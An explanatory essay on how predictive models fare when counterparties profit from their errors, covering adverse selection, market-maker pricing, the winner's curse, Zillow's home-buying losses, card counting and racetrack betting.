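# Predictive models in casinos and markets: adversarial data and exploitation by opponents

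## Estimating a fixed population and betting against someone

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate an unknown one. An insurer's model uses a customer's age to estimate their chance of dying within the year. A bookmaker's model uses two football teams' recent results to estimate the chance that the home side wins. The firm measures how often the model errs on past cases and relies on that figure when it puts money on new ones. This is sound if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones and the source does not respond to the model. The second condition may not hold in casinos, betting exchanges and financial markets, because the counterparty (the person or firm on the other side of a bet or trade) profits when the model errs and can often do something to make it err more.

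### Learning about a population

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, begins with the births and deaths that the pastor Caspar Neumann recorded in Breslau, now Wrocław, in the late 17th century. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley turned these records into a life table. It lists 598 people alive at age 20 and 592 at age 21, so a 20-year-old had about a 1% chance of dying within the year. It lists 142 at age 70 and 131 at age 71, a chance of nearly 8%. Halley's table did not influence how long people in Breslau lived. This kind of learning is passive estimation, in which the forecaster's rule does not affect who is in the population or what values they have.

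The modern theory starts with a population, which is every case the rule might be applied to, and a sample, which is the cases the forecaster has seen. It usually assumes that each case in the sample is drawn independently from the same population. Hardt and Recht's example is a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter at random, each time from the full list of eligible voters. One draw carries no information about the next, and every voter has the same chance each time.

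Score each guess with a loss, say 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Write $f$ for the rule, $X$ for the known facts and $Y$ for the outcome. The average error on the population and the average error on a sample of $n$ cases are then

$$R[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)\right], \qquad R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Nobody can compute the population figure without seeing the whole population, so forecasters use the sample figure in its place.

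The substitution works because chance deviations in independent draws partly cancel. Suppose the rule errs on 5% of the population. Each draw adds 1 to the count of errors with probability 0.05, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Variances of independent draws add, so the count over $n$ draws has variance $0.0475n$. Dividing the count by $n$ to get an average divides the variance by $n^2$, leaving $0.0475/n$. The typical miss is the square root of that, or about 2.2 percentage points with 100 cases, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000.

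This arithmetic works only if the forecaster fixed the rule before looking at the sample. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that measuring a fixed rule's error on fresh test cases is just a matter of estimating a mean. A firm that tunes its rule on its test cases will underestimate the error. This mistake can happen without an opponent, and testing on a fresh sample corrects it.

Passive estimation also assumes that facts and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, and that attempts to predict the outcomes don't change it. This assumption usually goes unstated, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) spells it out. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) found the same assumption in essentially all the data-mining algorithms of their day. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) writes $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of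 data that emerges once people are using a model with parameters $\theta$. Passive estimation is the special case in which $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. If $D(\theta)$ varies with $\theta$, the new cases may still be independent draws, but from a different population than the one the forecaster measured.

The assumption covers both which cases arrive and what values they have, and one part can fail without the other. At the time of Halley's table, King William III of England was raising money for a war by selling life annuities, contracts that pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The price was fourteen times the yearly payment, which Hardt and Recht call too low for the young and too high for the old. The price did not affect death rates, but it very plausibly affected the ages of the buyers. The king could therefore have misjudged his costs even if he had known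 every death rate in England exactly.

### What a bet adds

Suppose a contract sells for 60 cents and pays one dollar if a certain horse wins and nothing otherwise. The buyer risks 60 cents to gain 40, and the seller risks 40 to gain 60. If the horse's true chance is 65%, the buyer expects to make 0.65 × 40 − 0.35 × 60 = 5 cents, which is the true chance minus the price. The edge is the expected profit per unit staked, given the true probabilities. Here the buyer's edge is 5/60, or about 8.3%, and the seller's is −5/40, or −12.5%.

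The bet is zero-sum because one side's gain equals the other side's loss, whether or not the horse wins. If an exchange takes a commission, the two sides together lose that amount. Suppose the seller asked 60 cents because a model put the chance at 60%. The model's five-point error gives the buyer an expected profit of five cents. A newspaper tipster who printed the same 60% would make the same error, but nobody would profit from it unless someone bet at that price. Exploitation, in this sense, means profiting from a predictable error or habit of another player's model.

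Suppose a firm has a model that answers yes or no and is right on 95% of its population. The firm tested it on 10,000 random cases and counted about 500 errors. A counterparty who can choose the cases, and has learned to recognise the 5% the model gets wrong, brings only those, so the model is wrong every time. The 95% figure is still correct for cases drawn at random, but it doesn't apply to the cases the counterparty chooses.

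Average error weights each case by how often it occurs in the population, while worst-case error is the error rate on the cases where the model does worst. This model's average error is 5% and its worst-case error is 100%, and an opponent who picks cases pushes the firm's error rate from 5% towards 100%. The share of bets the opponent must supply to wipe out the firm's profit depends on the odds. If the firm bets one dollar to win one dollar, it makes an average of 90 cents on each random case and loses a dollar on each case the opponent chose, so it breaks even when the opponent supplies about 47% of the bets. But a firm that is 95% sure will usually have to accept worse odds. If it risks ten dollars to win one, it makes an average of 45 cents on each random case and loses ten dollars on each chosen one, so it breaks even when the opponent supplies only about 4.3% of the bets.

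Two things limit the damage. First, the opponent has to recognise the errors in advance, which is possible only if they follow a pattern. The forecast "the ball will not land on 17" is right for 36 of the 37 pockets on a European roulette wheel, or 97.3% of the time, but nobody can bet only on the spins when it will fail, because those are decided by chance. Second, exploiting the errors has to be worth the effort. In Dalvi and colleagues' formal model, which they tested on email spam, the adversary disguises a message only if fooling the filter is worth more than the effort of disguising it. A real opponent may therefore do much less damage than the worst case.

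In *Adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, Stucchio argues that facing an adversary is a matter for game theory rather than statistics. He was responding to Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, which describes methods that do almost as well as the best of a group of advisers, even if an adversary picks the data. The dispute seems partly to be over labels. The guarantee holds, but only relative to the advisers, so it helps little if all of them err on the cases the opponent picks.

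### Three questions to ask of the data

To find out which situation a forecaster is in, one can ask:

1. Would the same cases arrive if the forecaster used a different rule?
2. Would those cases have the same values?
3. Does anyone gain from the forecaster's errors?

Data are adversarial when someone who gains from a model's errors selects the cases or alters their values. Roulette data don't qualify, because the casino gains from a player's errors but doesn't select or alter the results. Data can also depend on a model's forecasts without being adversarial. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* gives the example of a lender who charges more to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The forecast changes the outcome, but the borrower is not trying to prove the lender wrong, and a default proves the lender right. Researchers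 call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as one kind of performative prediction, which seems right, since they are the cases in which someone gains from the error.

| Source of data | Same cases under another rule? | Same values? | Does anyone gain from the error? | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair roulette wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes, the casino | Passive |
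| Tomorrow's weather | Yes | Yes | Only if people bet on it | Passive |
| Drifting consumer taste | Mostly | Mostly, though they change over time | Perhaps a rival, who does not cause the drift | Drifting |
| Poker hand | No: opponents fold or play on according to one's habits | The cards yes, the bets no | Yes, the other players | Adversarial |
| Share price | No: the price one offers affects who trades | No: trading on a forecast moves the price | Yes, the counterparty | Adversarial |

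The roulette row describes a passive population even though the casino wants the player to lose, because the casino profits from the payout odds and has no need to interfere with the ball. A bet on one number pays 35 to 1 and wins once in 37 spins, so the player loses 2.7% of the stake on average, even with perfect knowledge of the wheel. Regulators also try to prevent operators of gambling machines from interfering with outcomes. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires that every possible outcome be available on each play, and that no machine change its behaviour according to the share of stakes it has actually kept. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* forbids "compensated" games, which its *Definition of terms* describes as games that adjust the chance of winning to previous payouts or intake. In effect, these rules require the operator to act as a passive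 population. The Nevada rule leaves one gap, because a machine may use facts about a player, including the player's skill, to decide which games to present.

Weather is the standard example of a passive source, and people now bet on it heavily. Gil (2026) reported in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that climate and weather contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, were on pace for 1.1 billion dollars a year. But these contracts settle on instrument readings, which a person can manipulate without changing the weather. In April 2026 the French weather service filed a police complaint over suspected tampering with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled bets on Paris temperatures. On one evening the reading jumped by five degrees in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket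 bets*. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) noted in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had yet confirmed the cause.

Drift is a change in the population over time. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cars from photographs. Pictures from the last few decades mislead it because car designs have changed, though car makers didn't change them to fool the model. Drift can do a lot of harm, but only by chance does it produce the cases a model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose new customers replace a tenth of a shop's old ones, and the 95% model does no better than a coin toss on them. Its accuracy drops to 90.5%. An opponent who supplies the same tenth of the cases, and chooses ones the model gets wrong, brings it down to 85.5%.

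The larger difference appears after the firm retrains. Fresh data repair the damage from drift until tastes change again, but an opponent studies the new model and looks for its new weak spot. Dalvi and colleagues noted that learning methods built for drift let the source of the data change over time, but not in response to the model itself. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, treat dependence on the deployed model as a mark of adversarial drift, along with the aim of making that model fail. Dependence alone doesn't show that there is an opponent. *Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that recommendations shape what people come to like, so a music service partly creates the tastes it measures.

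Poker involves both passive and adversarial data. A well-shuffled deck, like a roulette wheel, does not respond to the players, so a player can calculate the chance of a flush without considering anyone else at the table. But to infer an opponent's cards from a large bet, the player has to consider that the opponent chose the bet, possibly with the player's habits in mind.

In general, a forecaster cannot get the answers from the data alone. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) notes that one cannot know in advance whether a change in a stream of data is real drift or an attack. The first two questions are about what would happen under a different rule, and a record of what happened under one rule does not contain that information. An experiment can help. For example, a bookmaker can show different prices to two random halves of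 the customers and see whether the price changes who bets. The test is imperfect, because a patient opponent may hold back while it runs. It is easier to establish who gains from an error, because somebody has to collect the money.

Opponents can break the passive assumption in five ways. They can take only the bets that a forecaster has priced wrongly. They can compete away a pattern without planning to, as traders who find it trade on it until it is no longer profitable. They can send false signals, such as orders they intend to cancel. They can work out a model's next move and act before it. If the model learns from what its opponents do, they can also accept a loss today to train it to respond in a way that will cost it more later.

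## Who accepts the bet: losing money with an unbiased forecast

A counterparty can profit from a model without manipulating its data if it can estimate the right price more precisely than the model and is free to refuse offers. Better-informed counterparties tend to accept an offer mainly when it is mistaken in their favour, which is called adverse selection. A firm's forecasts can therefore be right on average across all its offers but wrong on the ones people accept, and the firm loses money on those errors.

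Mind Matters (2021) described the problem for companies that use an algorithm to make cash offers for homes. Even if the algorithm's estimates are unbiased and usually within 5% of market value, overpayments and underpayments don't balance out, because owners can turn down low offers. They have information about their homes that the algorithm lacks, and many have also talked to local estate agents. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the firm offers $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other. Its average error is zero, but the first owner sells to the firm and the second sells through an agent, so the firm loses $20,000.

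### The cost of an offer that people can refuse

Suppose an asset has true value $V$ and the forecast is $F = V + e$, where the error $e$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The forecast's owner offers to sell one unit at $F + s$ and to buy one at $F - s$. Someone who continuously makes both offers is called a market maker, and the gap between the two prices, here $2s$, is called the spread.

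A counterparty who knows $V$ sells to the owner only when the forecast is more than $s$ too high, and gains $e - s$. The same counterparty buys only when the forecast is more than $s$ too low, and gains $-e - s$. Normal errors are symmetric, so both cases cost the owner the same on average. The expected loss per offer is

$$L(s) = 2\int_s^\infty (e - s)\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)de = 2\left[\sigma\varphi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right) - s\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right].$$

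Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term in the brackets is the integral of $e$, weighted by its density, over all errors larger than $s$. It follows from the fact that the derivative of $-\sigma\varphi(e/\sigma)$ is $(e/\sigma)\varphi(e/\sigma)$. The second term accounts for the $s$ that the owner keeps whenever the error exceeds $s$.

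With no spread, the loss is about $0.80\sigma$, the average absolute error, because the counterparty picks whichever side of the offer is wrong. At $s = \sigma$, the loss falls to about $0.17\sigma$.

The owner needs other income to cover this loss. Suppose the remaining counterparties are uninformed, meaning they buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the forecast's error. Their gains and losses from the error cancel out, so each pays the owner $s$ on average. If a share $\mu$ of counterparties is informed, the owner breaks even when $(1 - \mu)s = \mu L(s)$, or $\mu = s/(s + L(s))$.

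| $s$ | Share of offers an informed counterparty accepts | Expected loss per offer to an informed counterparty | Informed share at which the owner breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80σ | 0% |
| 0.1σ | 92% | 0.70σ | 12% |
| 0.25σ | 80% | 0.57σ | 30% |
| 0.5σ | 62% | 0.40σ | 56% |
| σ | 32% | 0.17σ | 86% |

If the typical error is one dollar and the owner adds or subtracts 25 cents, the owner loses 57 cents per offer to an informed counterparty and earns 25 cents from an uninformed one. The owner loses money overall once more than about 30% of counterparties are informed, even though the forecast is unbiased and all the data behind it are true.

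These figures assume that informed counterparties know the value exactly, which overstates what most real ones know. They also assume that uninformed customers will pay any spread, which makes wide spreads look safer than they are. If instead the most each uninformed customer will pay to trade is uniformly distributed between 0 and $\sigma$, a share $1 - s/\sigma$ of them accepts, and the average revenue per uninformed customer is $s(1 - s/\sigma)$. A numerical search shows that the ratio of this revenue to the loss per informed counterparty is highest at about $s = 0.68\sigma$. Even there, the owner makes money only if fewer than about 42% of counterparties are informed. Above that share no spread breaks even, because one wide enough to limit the losses drives away too many uninformed customers. The owner can then only improve the forecast, find out who is asking for an offer, or stop making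 offers.

### Quotes that allow for who trades

A market maker can build this into the price by estimating the asset's value given that someone has just agreed to trade. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1985. In a simple version, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A share $\mu$ of traders knows the value, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability. Competition between market makers pushes their expected profit to zero.

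If the asset is worth 1, the next trader buys with probability $\mu + (1 - \mu)/2 = (1 + \mu)/2$, because every informed trader buys and so does half of the rest. If it is worth 0, the next trader buys with probability $(1 - \mu)/2$. These two probabilities add up to one, and the two values were equally likely to start with, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{ask} = P(V = 1 \mid \text{buy}) = \frac{1 + \mu}{2}, \qquad \text{bid} = P(V = 1 \mid \text{sell}) = \frac{1 - \mu}{2}.$$

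The market maker sells at the ask price and buys at the bid price, and the spread between them is $\mu$. With 20% informed traders, the ask is 0.60 and the bid is 0.40. The market maker loses 0.40 on each informed trade and makes 0.10 on average on each uninformed one. There are four times as many uninformed trades, so the gains and losses cancel. Uninformed traders therefore pay for the market maker's losses to informed traders through the spread, which in this model includes no reward for the market maker's work or risk.

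The market maker also has to change its quotes after each trade. Once somebody has bought at 0.60, it should put the chance that the asset is worth 1 at 60%. Applying Bayes' rule again gives a new ask of about 0.69 and a new bid of 0.50. A market maker that kept selling at 0.60 would be ignoring the evidence in its own order book, and would be as exposed as one that is slow to update its quotes after news.

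### Auctions and the winner's curse

In an auction, selection can cost a bidder money even if nobody is better informed than anyone else, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an office building that would be worth the same to all of them. Each has an unbiased estimate of its value, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million. If each bids its own estimate and the highest bidder pays its bid, the company with the highest error wins. The highest of five such errors averages about $1.16 million, so the winner overpays by that much on average. The average overpayment would be about $0.56 million with two bidders and about $1.54 million with ten.

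A bidder can avoid it by assuming its own estimate is the highest and bidding what the building would be worth in that case. In this example, if all five companies take $1.16 million off their estimates, the same company still wins but breaks even on average. To make a profit, they have to take off more. Having more rivals normally pushes a bidder to offer more, but here it also means the highest estimate is likely to be further above the building's true value, so bidders have to take more off their estimates.

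A careful bidder may rarely win against careless ones. If the other four companies bid their raw estimates, a company that bids exactly the true value wins only when all four have underestimated it, which happens one time in 16. The rest of the time it neither loses nor earns anything. The curse depends on the bidders estimating a value that is the same for all of them. Someone who buys a painting to hang at home and knows what it is worth to them doesn't overpay just because other people wanted it less.

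### Why anyone trades

Taken far enough, this reasoning seems to rule out trade between people who are only trying to profit from what they know. For example, two players might each draw a card from a pack numbered 1 to 10, where higher cards are worth more and the players may swap if both agree. The holder of the 10 will never swap. The holder of the 9 could therefore only receive a lower card, so they won't swap either. The same is then true of the 8, and so on down. Only the holder of the 1 would agree to swap, so no swap takes place.

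Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. The theorem applies to rational traders who start from the same probabilities, do not like risk for its own sake, and have already made every exchange that benefits them for reasons other than new information. They then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), nobody can expect to gain from that trade.

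Suppose two traders care only about expected money. Let $p$ be the price, and let $T$ be the event that both accept. A buyer who takes the seller's acceptance into account will accept only on information that makes the expected value of $V - p$ at least zero. Averaging over all the information on which the buyer accepts gives $\mathbb{E}[V - p \mid T] \geq 0$. The same argument for the seller gives $\mathbb{E}[p - V \mid T] \geq 0$. These two expectations sum to zero, so each must be zero. Traders who dislike risk even slightly will refuse to take it on for no expected gain.

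People do trade in enormous volume, so some of the theorem's assumptions must fail. Many traders want something other than a profit from information. A pension fund sells bonds because it needs cash, an airline buys fuel contracts to protect itself against a price rise, and some gamblers enjoy gambling. These are the uninformed customers who pay the spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Traders may also start from different probabilities and draw different conclusions from the same facts. Some are overconfident or never ask why the other side accepted. The theorem is most useful to a firm with a forecasting model as a check. If the firm cannot say which of these reasons leads its counterparties to trade, it may be the one making the mistake.

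### What happens to orders that fill

Adverse selection is hard to measure in ordinary market data because traders choose when to place their orders. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by trading real money without trying to predict the price. For a week in February 2024, they kept one minimum-sized order to buy at the best buying price and another to sell at the best selling price in a bitcoin contract on the exchange Binance. They cancelled an order only if the market moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 (about 55%) filled.

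The chance that an order filled was easy to predict and depended mainly on how many orders were waiting at the best price on each side. It fell to about 30% when the order had to join a long queue and the queue on the other side was short, and exceeded 90% in the opposite case. But the orders most likely to fill tended to be worth the least afterwards. Filled orders lost about 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on average over the next few seconds, or 0.3 after the rebate the exchange pays to traders who post offers.

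The main reason is that the best buying price can't fall until sellers fill the buy orders at that price or buyers withdraw them. A buy order left in place therefore always fills before the price drops below it. If the price rises first, the order stays unfilled. The trader thus makes every purchase that is about to show a loss and misses many that would have shown a gain. The size of the loss also depends on the order's position in the queue. When an order's own queue was long and the opposite one short, orders filled from the front lost an average of 0.06 basis points over the following second, compared with 0.78 for orders filled from the back.

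Albers and colleagues then used the same orders to test a simple strategy assumed to work in many academic models. It buys at the best buying price, sells at the best selling price, and collects the spread and the rebates. In about three days and seven hours it lost almost 60%. The most common result of a round trip was a small profit, but larger losses were frequent enough to outweigh these gains. The price often moved against the strategy after one order filled, so it had to place the other order again at a worse price. A second experiment in August 2024, which placed orders every ten seconds, had nearly identical results. Albers and colleagues also cite an earlier study of US Treasury markets that reached the same conclusion.

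This is strong evidence that the offers people accept differ from the offers a trader makes, since nobody chose when to place the orders. It is weaker evidence about informed traders, because a large uninformed seller can also use up a queue and push the price down. The strategy was also deliberately naive, and professional market makers survive partly by cancelling orders that it would have left in place.

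### Algorithms that learn to protect themselves

A market maker that can learn from its own profits and losses might not need a theory of informed trading. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested this in simulation in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*. Two algorithms compete to sell an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Each client values the asset at its true worth plus a private amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5. The client buys from the cheaper seller if the price is no higher than that valuation. At a price of 2.68, a client buys about 60% of the time when the asset is worth 4 and about 30% of the time when it is worth 0. The assets sold at that price are therefore worth 2.68 on average, compared with 2 for all assets, so the seller just breaks even. This break-even price is called the Glosten–Milgrom price.

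The algorithms are given none of this information. They use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible action, here each of 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9. After each client, an algorithm updates its estimate for the price it has just charged, giving 1% of the weight to the latest profit and 99% to the old estimate. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time passes. Each simulation ran for a million clients and was repeated 1,000 times.

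The algorithms learned to cover the cost of adverse selection. They charged more when clients were informed about the asset's value than in a control version, where clients were just as likely to buy at any given price but their decisions were unrelated to that value. They made money on average in every setting tested.

The algorithms charged far more than they needed to. Their final price averaged 4.97 and was above 2.68 in all 1,000 runs. They had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. When both charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client, and one that cut its price to 4.90 would earn 0.59. But the profit from a single client at 4.90 has a standard deviation of 1.71, so an algorithm needs many trials to detect the difference, and by then it has nearly stopped experimenting. The algorithms weren't colluding, because they had no memory of their rival's past prices and so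 couldn't punish a price cut. Surprisingly, the margin above the break-even price was smaller when clients were informed, because profits varied less in that case and the feedback was less noisy.

Colliard and colleagues also changed the asset's volatility after training. When volatility rose and informed clients became more costly, the algorithms quickly raised their prices. When it fell, they kept their prices unchanged, because the higher profits reinforced their current choice. Learning from results can therefore protect a market maker, at least against clients who follow a fixed rule. An opponent with something to gain might change its behaviour to mislead the algorithms, which these clients never did.

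### Zillow's homes

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes at prices based on its own estimates and tried to resell them at a profit. Michigan Public (2021) reported that this business, Zillow Offers, lost about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November, Zillow (2021) said it would close the business. RISMedia (2021) put the expected write-down at around $550 million over the second half of the year.

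People disagree about what went wrong. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company expected, and according to Fortune (2021) he gave volatile price forecasts as a main reason for overpaying. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* attributes the losses to adverse selection instead. If a home had a fault that the formula missed, Zillow would offer too much, and the homeowner would be among the most likely to accept. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) gives adverse selection as one possible reason. Stanford's business school reported that the closure did not surprise its finance professor Amit Seru, who had co-written a working paper on such companies a year earlier.

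Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for some months later. If it expected the whole market to rise and the market didn't, it would lose money on every home, including those whose owners had no special knowledge. Adverse selection would cost it money even if it had predicted the market perfectly. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare the offers that owners refused with what those homes later sold for. If the refused offers were also too high, the market forecast was wrong. If they were about right or too low, and only the accepted offers were too high, the problem was selection. The total loss can't show which explanation is right, since either problem would cause one. Barton's statement can't either, because a company that looks only at the homes it bought will see adverse selection as forecast error.

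The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose a firm's estimates have a standard deviation of 5%, it offers 5% below each estimate, and owners know exactly what their homes are worth. Owners accept 16% of the offers, and the firm overpays by about 2.6% on those. If the firm also misjudges the market, so that its estimates are 5% too high on average, owners accept 50% of the offers and the average overpayment rises to 4%. The firm then buys three times as many homes just when its estimates are worst, and its loss per offer is almost five times as high. Zillow's purchases in its last full quarter before the announcement fit this pattern, though a plan to expand quickly would also explain them. Both problems probably contributed to its losses, but the published totals don't show how much each one cost.

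### Dealers who want informed customers

Pinter, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection*, found that dealers in British government bonds charged informed clients less than other clients, although the theory so far suggests that a market maker should charge informed customers more if it can recognise them. Dealers in this market know who is asking for a price. The study covered trades between 21 main dealers and 576 clients from August 2011 to December 2017. It classed hedge funds and asset managers as informed if their trading profits, relative to volume, were in the top third of that group. These clients paid about 0.5 basis points less than insurers, pension funds and other less sophisticated clients who traded the same bond with the same dealer on the same day.

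Their explanation is that the dealer is buying information. If a well-informed fund sells to a dealer, the dealer learns that the price will probably fall. Since other dealers don't see the trade, the dealer can lower its quotes before they do. It then attracts customers who want to buy and leaves its rivals with those who want to sell, so the rivals suffer a winner's curse. In the basic model, the value of this information exactly offsets the dealer's loss to the informed client, so that client pays no spread and the uninformed customers pay the whole cost.

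The same data also showed ordinary adverse selection. An informed client paid more on those of its trades that better predicted where prices would go. A dealer may want a well-informed fund as a customer and still be wary of its most confident orders. The 0.5-basis-point discount could be partly circular, because getting better prices also makes a client look more profitable. With other measures of performance, the gap was 0.3 to 0.45 basis points, which suggests that the method of identifying informed clients accounts for some of the discount but not all of it.

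The effect was much larger in a crisis. Czech and Monroe (2025), in *Dealers, Information, and Liquidity Crises in Safe Assets*, studied the British bond market in autumn 2022, when a government budget announcement made prices fall sharply and forced pension funds to sell. They compared trades in the same bond with the same dealer within 30 minutes of each other. At the height of the crisis, informed investors paid about 20 basis points less than others, whereas trading had cost about 3 basis points before it. They got no discount on short-term bonds, whose value depends less on new information. Dealers who had traded more with informed investors then raised costs for uninformed ones by about 10 basis points, and made money in the anonymous market where dealers trade with each other.

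These findings limit the theory more than they contradict it. The dealers still expect to lose on the informed trade, but they accept the loss because they can recover the money from someone else. To do that, they have to know who the customer is, keep the trade private for a while, and have other customers to trade with afterwards. A firm that buys homes or posts offers on an anonymous exchange has much less opportunity to do this.

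### When to trade anyway

Some traders extend the warning to almost any deal, reasoning that other people have probably passed up any opportunity that is still available, and that anyone keen to take the other side may know something. This is a good reason to lower one's estimate after an offer is accepted, but not a reason to avoid trading. A shopper who buys milk doesn't need to wonder what the shop knows, because the shop profits from selling milk at the marked price and the shopper would rather have the milk than the money. The warning matters most when the other side's only visible reason to trade is that it thinks the price is wrong.

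Even then, a trader with better information should buy, though how much better it has to be depends on the price. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $20, and the seller, who will accept $10, thinks it is worth $8. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the investor should weight each by the inverse of its variance. With equally large errors, the combined estimate is $14, and the investor should buy at $10. If the seller's typical error is a third as large as the investor's, the seller's estimate gets nine times the weight, the combined estimate falls to $9.20, and the investor should decline. The racetrack bettor Bill Benter made this kind of correction when he combined his model with the public odds. In most markets the other side's estimate is hidden, and a trader has to infer it from the price and from how readily people accept offers.

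In *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis describes how the investor Michael Burry began buying shares in June 2001 in Avant!, a software company accused of stealing a competitor's code. The company had $100 million in cash and was generating another $100 million a year, but its market value was only $250 million. Burry paid $12 a share at first and kept buying as the price fell to $2. Another company later took Avant! over for $22 a share. Burry had studied the company closely and could plausibly argue that others were selling too cheaply because of the scandal. But the story is famous because it ended well, and an investor who was wrong about a similar company could have felt just as sure.

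A trader who makes many trades can check their confidence by recording how the price moves after each trade and comparing that with how it moves after offers nobody took. If prices keep moving against the completed trades, the people on the other side know more than the trader, even if the model looks accurate on the full set of cases.

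## Casinos, racetracks and bookmakers

Whether a good model makes money at gambling depends on who the gambler is up against and how they can respond. A roulette wheel behaves the same way whatever the player believes. A blackjack player can also estimate the remaining cards without affecting them, but the casino watches how the player bets and may end the game. Racetrack bettors play against each other, because their money sets the odds. A bookmaker sets the odds itself, studies its customers and decides how much each may stake.

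### Roulette and blackjack

An American roulette wheel has two green numbers, so a bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar, about twice the loss on a European wheel. A slot machine also, on average, pays out less than it takes in, but players usually can't work out its odds by looking at it.

To beat roulette, a player needs information that the payouts don't reflect. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a hidden computer that timed the ball and the wheel to predict roughly where the ball would land. They estimated their edge at 44%, but broken wires kept them from betting seriously. A casino can defeat this method by closing the betting before releasing the ball. Nevada outlawed such devices in 1985.

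Blackjack is different because the dealer doesn't put used cards back before each hand. The player and the dealer each try to get closer to 21 without going over, and the dealer must draw on 16 or less and stop at 17. In *Beat the Dealer* (1962), Thorp explained how a player can track the cards to tell when the remaining ones are favourable. Aces and cards worth ten help the player, partly because an ace with a ten pays the player 3 to 2, but the player loses only the stake when the dealer gets it. The dealer also goes over 21 more often when many high cards remain, and the player can reduce the same risk by stopping at 16, where the dealer must draw. With a full pack, the chance of drawing an ace and a ten is 2 × (4/52) × (16/51), or 4.8%. If the first ten cards dealt are all between 2 and 9, it rises to 7.4%.

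Most counters now use a simpler system than Thorp's original ones. They add one for each card from 2 to 6, subtract one for each ten or ace, and divide the total by the number of packs left. As a rule of thumb, the player starts about half a percent behind and gains half a percent for each point of this ratio. With a total of +8 and four packs left, the ratio is 2 and the player's edge is about 0.5%. The counter bets the minimum most of the time and far more when the edge is positive.

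Casinos act against card counters, although counting has no effect on the cards themselves. An employee who counts the same cards can see whether a customer's bets rise and fall with the count. Casinos also use more packs and shuffle earlier, which leaves counters fewer favourable hands. Nevada casinos may bar counters, but New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1982 that casinos there may not. In 1964 Las Vegas casinos tightened the rules of blackjack, but they soon relented because ordinary customers stayed away. Market makers who widen their spreads to protect themselves from better-informed traders also risk losing ordinary customers.

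Counters respond by disguising their bets, which costs money. Suppose a counter plays 100 hands an hour, betting $100 on 20 hands with an edge of 1% and $10 on 80 hands with an edge of −0.5%. The expected profit is $16 an hour, but it falls to $11.50 if the counter also bets $100 on ten of the bad hands to confuse the casino. In the 1970s, teams found a cheaper disguise. Several members count at different tables while betting the minimum, and signal to a partner who joins a table only when the count is high. The partner bets heavily on every hand, so the casino sees no change in bet size.

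### Betting against the crowd at the racetrack

Bill Benter counted cards until Las Vegas casinos barred him. In the mid-1980s he moved to Hong Kong with a partner, Alan Woods, to bet on horses. Betting there is pari-mutuel, which means the operator pools all the stakes on a race, keeps a fixed share, and divides the rest among the winning bettors in proportion to their stakes. The operator earns the same share whoever wins, so it has little reason to bar a skilled customer. A bettor's opponents are the other bettors, and the fraction of the pool on each horse serves as the public's estimate of its chance of winning.

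Benter started from a method that Bolton and Chapman had fitted to 200 races in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (1986). It gives each horse a score, a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race. The horse's estimated chance is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the horses in the race. Even with this method, Benter and Woods lost $120,000 in their first season.

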